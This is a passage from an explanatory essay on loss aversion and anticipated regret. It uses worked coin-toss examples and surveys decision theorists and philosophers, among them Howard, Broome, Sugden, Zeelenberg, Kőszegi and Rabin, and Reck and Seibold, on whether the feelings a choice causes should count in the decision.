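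The instruction therefore affected both choices and bodily reactions. But it may have lowered the estimate of λ by changing which results people added together, without changing how much a loss mattered to them. Suppose a player's true λ is 2.25, and she judges two identical tosses as a pair. If she could win £200 on each toss, she will accept a possible loss of up to £123 on each. A researcher who assumed that she judged each toss separately would estimate her λ at 200 ÷ 123, or about 1.6, even though she weighed overall losses as before.

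This also limits when the advice is useful. It suits Samuelson's colleague if he will face many small, independent bets, because he would be right to see one toss as part of a series. It would be bad advice for Laura if she were about to put all her savings into one company. A professional trader usually has many positions and a limit on how much she can lose, and Laura wouldn't gain either by imitating the trader's attitude.

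The experiments don't show that the effect lasts. The same people chose under both instructions, so they could evidently change their approach on request, but they might return to their old one without reminders. Some may have taken more risks because they thought a trader would, although that doesn't easily explain why they sweated less. The bets involved real money, but not enough to threaten anyone's savings, and the follow-up studies came from the same line of research. The result would be more convincing if a separate research group repeated the work with larger stakes.

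Many companies sell emotional training to traders, but *Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?* warns that much of it has only a loose basis in research. A good test would randomly assign investors to training or to an equally long course on something else, then follow their real accounts for a year or more. Researchers would have to measure loss aversion (λ), mood after losses and trading after losses separately, because training could improve one without the others. They would also have to count everyone who dropped out, because the training could look successful without helping anyone if the people who lost most were the ones who left.

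## Should a decision count the feelings it will cause?

Even if training can make losses easier to bear, most people will make their next investment with the feelings they already have. A player who expects losing a bet to upset her has to decide whether that is a good reason to refuse it.

Ten plays of the recurring bet show how much depends on the answer. They are worth £500 on average, and she should expect to lose about five of them. Suppose she sees every result and would pay £100 to be spared the distress of each loss. Her distress then costs £500 on average, which cancels the whole gain. If each loss costs her more than £100 in distress, she does better to refuse. (This ignores her pleasure at wins. If each win also brought pleasure worth £30, the distress would have to exceed £130.)

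Now suppose that single losses don't bother her and she is upset only if she finishes behind. That happens about 17% of the time, so refusing makes sense only if avoiding that distress is worth more than about £2,900 to her. When she finishes behind, she is down £216 on average, so she would have to mind the feeling more than thirteen times as much as the lost money.

| Plays | Average gain | Distress that justifies refusing, if every loss hurts | Distress that justifies refusing, if only an overall loss hurts |
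|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | £100 per loss | £100 |
| 10 | £500 | £100 per loss | about £2,900 |
| 100 | £5,000 | £100 per loss | about £11.5 million |

These prices matter only if distress belongs in the calculation, and some decision theorists think it doesn't.

### Only prospects matter

Howard (1992), in *In Praise of the Old Time Religion*, defends standard decision analysis. He was alarmed when a prominent theorist told him that he would reject one of its accepted norms in some of his own decisions. Zeelenberg quotes Howard's view that "My preferences must be based on prospects", meaning the futures a person faces. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

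1. A choice can change only the future.
2. So a person should judge an option only by the futures it might lead to.
3. The price she once paid, and the results she would have had from options she rejected, are not part of those futures.
4. So neither should affect her choice.

This is a good argument against letting Laura's purchase price decide whether she sells, apart from tax and the special cases philosophers have raised about sunk costs. It doesn't rule out counting expected regret, though, because her misery over the £1,100 she would have had in the fund may be part of her future even though the money isn't. Howard calls regret "a bad thought", but to exclude it from the decision he also needs the premise that a person shouldn't arrange her choices around such thoughts.

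The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner argued in 1992 that regret is unreasonable, an argument Briley (2019) sets out in *The Normative Justifications of Regret*. Bittner holds that someone who has done something bad is already worse off for it, and regret adds to her misery. The usual defence is that the pain helps her do better in future. Bittner replies that a reasonable person can understand what she did, know that it was bad and do better without the pain. Briley objects that people may be unable to judge their own conduct bad without feeling anything, in which case they could not learn the lesson without the pain. That objection is more convincing about betraying a friend than about losing a coin toss, because a player who accepted good odds did nothing bad and has nothing to learn from how the coin landed.

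But an unreasonable feeling can still be unpleasant. Someone who knows that flying is safe may be terrified for six hours anyway, and she is sensible to count that fear when she compares the plane with the train. Bittner gives the player a reason to get rid of her regret, but no reason to plan as if it had already gone.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) distinguishes felt regret from mistakes that a person could have seen in advance. Someone who loses a good bet may feel regret without having made such a mistake. Hammond proves that anyone who avoids all such mistakes, in every possible sequence of decisions, must obey the main axioms of expected utility theory. But the proof takes as given which consequences matter to the person, so it can't settle whether distress should be one of them.

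### Feelings as consequences

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. A person should judge an option by everything that matters to her about its possible outcomes.
2. Her own distress matters to her.
3. So she should count it along with the money.

Bell took this view in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. He suggested that adding regret to expected utility might describe people's choices more accurately and also give them better advice. In a follow-up paper, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, he considered people who would pay a premium to avoid regretting a wrong choice. The decision theorist Rakesh Sarin, quoted by Zeelenberg, wrote in 1992 that an analysis should include anxiety and regret because they are real to the person, but that an adviser should also point out the cost of avoiding them. For ten plays of the toss, that cost is £500 on average.

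Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, illustrate the issue with an imagined patient, Ms Jones, who is choosing between two treatments for lung cancer. An analyst asks her to picture drawing one of 100 balls, each marked with how long she would live under treatment A and under treatment B. The two results are the same on 78 balls, so he suggests she consider only the other 22. In ten of those cases treatment A kills her at once, and in the other twelve it gives her at least five years. Treatment B gives her between one and five years in nearly all 22.

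Ms Jones might then ask whether, after choosing A, she would find out what B would have given her. The analyst may think this shouldn't matter, but Bell and colleagues reply that it may matter to her, and that someone who wants to help real people has to deal with that.

The obvious objection is that a theory that counts feelings can excuse any choice. Someone who refuses a bet on a coin toss can say she was avoiding distress, and if she accepts it, she can say she was avoiding regret over a missed win. A manager who pays £20,000 to finish software that will earn £15,000 can say she was avoiding the pain of waste.

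Putting a monetary value on the feeling in advance removes much of this freedom. Suppose the player says that seeing each loss distresses her as much as losing another £150. She should then refuse the toss when the prize is £200, but accept it when the prize is above £250. She should also accept ten plays if a friend will tell her only the total, unless finishing behind would upset her far more than a single loss does. If she refuses both the larger prize and the ten plays, either her figure was wrong or distress wasn't her reason. The manager has to value the relief at more than £5,000 and explain why the firm's owners should pay for it.

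### When two outcomes count as different

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, considers making the circular preferences in regret theory consistent by including the rejected option in the description of each outcome. But if people may always redescribe outcomes this way, the axiom of rational choice that forbids circular preferences no longer rules anything out.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the Alps over staying home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences are consistent if staying home after turning down the Alps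 really is worse than staying home after turning down Rome, and circular if it isn't.

Broome's test treats a loss that causes distress as a different outcome from the same loss without it, because it is rational to prefer less pain. But some people may give losses more weight than gains in their choices without feeling them more strongly, a pattern for which Charpentier and colleagues found some evidence. If two descriptions of the same bank balance feel the same to such a person, calling one of them a loss gives her no reason to avoid it, so the test does not justify her loss aversion.

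Sugden raises two difficulties for this kind of answer. One is the philosopher David Hume's view that feelings and desires are neither reasonable nor unreasonable, except when they rest on false beliefs. If Hume was right, reason can't determine which differences justify a preference, and Maurice's dislike of seeming cowardly doesn't need anyone's approval.

The other difficulty is measuring the utility of outcomes that include regret. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, a theorist can attach any consequence to any event, and measures a consequence's utility by finding a bet that the person likes exactly as much. This works for £50 but not for "£0 after declining a toss that would have won £200", because nobody can offer that as a prize in some other bet. Someone who includes regret in the outcome therefore can't rely on Savage's proof that utilities exist. According to Sugden,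 Broome replies that a person can judge one outcome to be better overall than another even if she could never face a choice between them.

The difficulty is smaller when a person can put a price on the distress directly. The player can ask herself what she would pay for a pill that prevented it, and she can at least imagine making that choice.

### Counting only what she will feel

Zeelenberg takes a position between these two. He accepts that anticipated regret can be a rational basis for a choice if the person correctly predicts when she will feel it and how strongly. He draws on the psychologists Deborah Frisch and Steven Jones, who call a decision accurate when the things that influence the choice also influence the experience that follows. Suppose the player expects £150 worth of distress from losing one toss but would actually feel only £60 worth. The toss is worth 50 − ½ × 150 = −£25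 by her forecast, but 50 − ½ × 60 = +£20 by what she would actually feel, so she should accept. The condition matters because people often overestimate how much a loss will hurt.

People who choose on behalf of others are an exception. John Hershey and Jonathan Baron argued in 1987 that such people should ignore their own regret, because someone else will live with the result. For example, a trustee who keeps a child's savings in cash to avoid blaming herself for a crash protects her own peace of mind at the child's expense.

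Zeelenberg treats regret about past decisions differently. He regards it as a sunk cost, which gives no rational ground for a new choice, but he thinks it can still help people learn. He describes an experiment in which participants managed a lorry company and chose between a bridge and a tunnel for each delivery. They arrived late half the time whatever they chose. After some of the delays, they learned that the other route would have been quicker. They later overestimated how often this had happened and underestimated how often both routes had been slow. Regret made the delays easier to remember, but it also led participants to misjudge the traffic.

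The comparison with sunk costs is also only partly right. Laura can't undo the regret she felt last month, but if she winces whenever she sees the shares in her account, selling them might stop that. This is a future benefit, and on Zeelenberg's own principles she may count it in her decision if she predicts it correctly.

His position also needs a way to measure what people feel. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, who distinguished decision utility from experienced utility, proposed recording how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment and adding up the results. If the player feels 4 points below neutral for 30 minutes and 1 point below for the next two hours, her total is −120 − 120 = −240 point-minutes. The half-hour of sharp pain counts as much as the two hours of mild gloom, although she may remember only the sharp pain.

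This measurement could correct a bad forecast, but someone still has to decide what 240 point-minutes of unhappiness are worth in pounds. If the player decides, her answer depends on her decision utility, which the measurement was supposed to check. But she would at least be pricing unhappiness she had observed rather than imagined.

### Which description should govern?

Feelings also depend on how a person describes the bet to herself. Suppose the player has £100 in her purse. One adviser offers her an even chance of winning £200 or losing £100. Another asks whether she would rather go home with £100 or take an even chance of going home with £300 or nothing. The two offers have the same outcomes and the same chances. With λ at 2.25 and no curvature, the first bet is worth −12.5, so she refuses. If the second offer leads her to count up from an empty purse, she sees no losses, and she accepts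 because the bet is worth 150 and keeping her money is worth 100.

Changes in wording can affect much more serious choices. Bell and colleagues discuss a study by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and Tversky, in which patients, graduate students and doctors imagined having lung cancer. When the researchers described the treatments by how many people survived, 37% chose the one that caused no immediate deaths, compared with 61% when they described the same treatments by how many people died. Most of those who learned they had been inconsistent wanted to change an answer, but they weren't sure which one.

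If a player counts her feelings, and they depend on how the toss is described, she could use the description that will be on her mind when the result arrives. Zeelenberg cites an experiment in which everyone ate the same minced beef. People who had heard that it was 75% lean found it less fatty and better than those who had heard that it was 25% fat. The description still affected them as they ate, so a diner who took it into account would accurately predict her experience. With the toss, a player who finds her purse empty on the bus home will probably feel that she has lost £100, whatever the second adviser told her.

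Alternatively, some descriptions may be better than others. Hammond quotes an example of Savage's, in which a man is buying a car for $2,134.56. He is tempted to order it with a radio for another $93.85, which seems small beside the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, and he concludes that he was about to make an error. Describing the radio as a separate purchase is better because it reminds him of what else the money could buy.

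Hammond also quotes a general test along these lines, suggested by the economist Itzhak Gilboa. A person's behaviour is irrational for her if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The car buyer's first plan fails this test, and he knows how to correct the plan. McNeil's participants also failed the test, but it doesn't show which of their answers to correct.

Sugden thinks there may sometimes be no right description. He imagines Jane, who can't decide between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a coin lands heads ten times in a row. She takes whichever option the wording happens to make prominent, and admits that different wording would have led her to choose the other. Her preferences are incomplete, and Sugden finds no false belief or error of logic in her choice. That seems fair when the options are so hard to rank and differ by less than £5 on average, but incomplete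 preferences are a poor excuse for turning down £500 because of how an offer was worded.

In 2006 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to get. On this view, the player's feelings depend on what she was planning to do.

Suppose a woman is offered a bet with an even chance of winning £200 or losing £100. Besides the money itself, each pound above what she expected brings pleasure worth £1, and each pound below it brings pain worth £3.50. If she expected to decline, she compares every result with zero. Winning is then worth 200 + 200 = £400 and losing is worth −100 − 350 = −£450, so playing is worth −£25 on average, while declining is worth £0. If she expected to play, she compares each result with both possible outcomes of the bet, weighted equally. Declining then feels bad because she gives up an even chance of winning that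 she had expected to take.

| | Value of declining | Value of playing |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to decline | 0 | −25 |
| She expected to play | −300 | −137.5 |

In either case she does best to carry out her plan, so her feelings at the moment of choice can support either playing or declining. Kőszegi and Rabin propose comparing the plans she would actually stick to and choosing the best. Here that means planning to decline, which is worth 0, rather than planning to play, which is worth −137.5. This recommendation still counts her feelings of gain and loss in full, whereas judged by money alone, playing is worth +£50 whatever she expected.

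### Loss aversion as a bias or a preference

Governments face the same question when they decide whether a policy makes people better off. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but that works badly if some of their choices are mistakes. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, put the disagreement into a single number, π. In simplified form:

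welfare = ordinary value + π × (feelings about gains and losses).

Reck and Seibold use a weight, π, for how much feelings of loss should count. Setting π to 1 means treating loss aversion as a genuine preference and counting the feelings in full. Setting it to 0 means treating loss aversion as a bias and not counting them, even though they still influence what people do. Reck and Seibold regard the choice of π as a value judgement that policymakers have to make.

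Their model has no risk, but the same idea is easy to apply to the toss. With λ at 2.25 and no curvature, the extra weight on the loss lowers the bet's value by ½ × 1.25 × 100 = 62.5, so the bet is worth 50 − 62.5π. Its value is −12.5 if loss aversion is a preference (π = 1) and +50 if it is a bias (π = 0).

Reck and Seibold allow π to be only 0 or 1, but evidence about feelings might support a value in between. Merkle's investors had a λ of about 2.2 when they forecast returns and about 1.2 when they looked back on them. Treating λ in experience as the right standard is a value judgement, but if we make it, only 0.2 of the 1.2 by which the forecast λ exceeds 1 reflects how losses feel. That makes π about one-sixth and the toss worth about +40.

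Some decisions don't depend on whether the feelings they cause should count. Reck and Seibold study retirement in Germany, where unusually many people stop work at exactly the official "normal" age. In the simplest version of their model, workers treat that age as a reference point, and retiring later feels like a loss of leisure. If the government raises the official age by a year, workers in the model gain whether that feeling is a bias or a genuine preference. If it is a bias, it had been making them retire too early, and the change brings them closer to the age they would choose without it. If it is a genuine preference, they gain because the same amount of leisure now compares better with the new standard.

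A financial reward for working longer, by contrast, does require the government to decide about π. The reward can help if early retirement is a mistake, but a large one would distort people's choices if it isn't.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that the official age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold don't recommend that. They point out that workers may also have a reference point for their spending, which could reverse the result, and that people might stop believing in an extreme official age.

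### Feelings that are cheap to change

If a person can avoid a feeling cheaply, it shouldn't count for more in her decision than the cost of avoiding it. Suppose again that each loss the player sees causes her distress equivalent to losing £150. Ten plays win her £500 on average, but she would see five losses on average, so the plays are worth £500 − 5 × £150 = −£250 to her and she should refuse. If a friend offers to toss the coin for her and report only the total, in return for a £20 lunch, she should accept unless finishing behind would cause her distress equivalent to losing more than about £2,800.

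She might also try to change how she thinks about the result. In *When should we regret?*, McQueen (2017) argues that people should reject regret about a decision that was justified, given their values and the information they had at the time. One of his examples is Sam, who loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. Sam needn't order it again, but she has no reason to reproach herself. A player who accepted the toss knowing the odds is in a similar position. McQueen concludes that people should also worry less about future regret. He admits that a feeling may persist after someone rejects it, though he thinks rejecting it can help. If the player has tried this before and still lay awake, she should count the bad night when deciding.

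Briley objects that McQueen's rule would make it harder to learn from the past. He imagines a man who spent his youth getting into fights because everyone around him admired it. By McQueen's standard, the man has nothing to regret because he acted on the values he held then, but regret might be part of how he became a better person. The objection matters less for someone who lost a coin toss than for an investor whose confidence was misplaced. She may have acted on her honest beliefs every time and still need something to make her question them.

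The player could instead learn to refuse without minding the wins she missed. That would also protect her from regret, but she would forgo £500 on average for every ten plays she refused. If she could change either feeling equally easily, the money would be a good reason to work on her fear of losing.

That reasoning assumes she can afford to lose the £100. If that money is her rent, she could still lose her flat even if a pill removed the distress.
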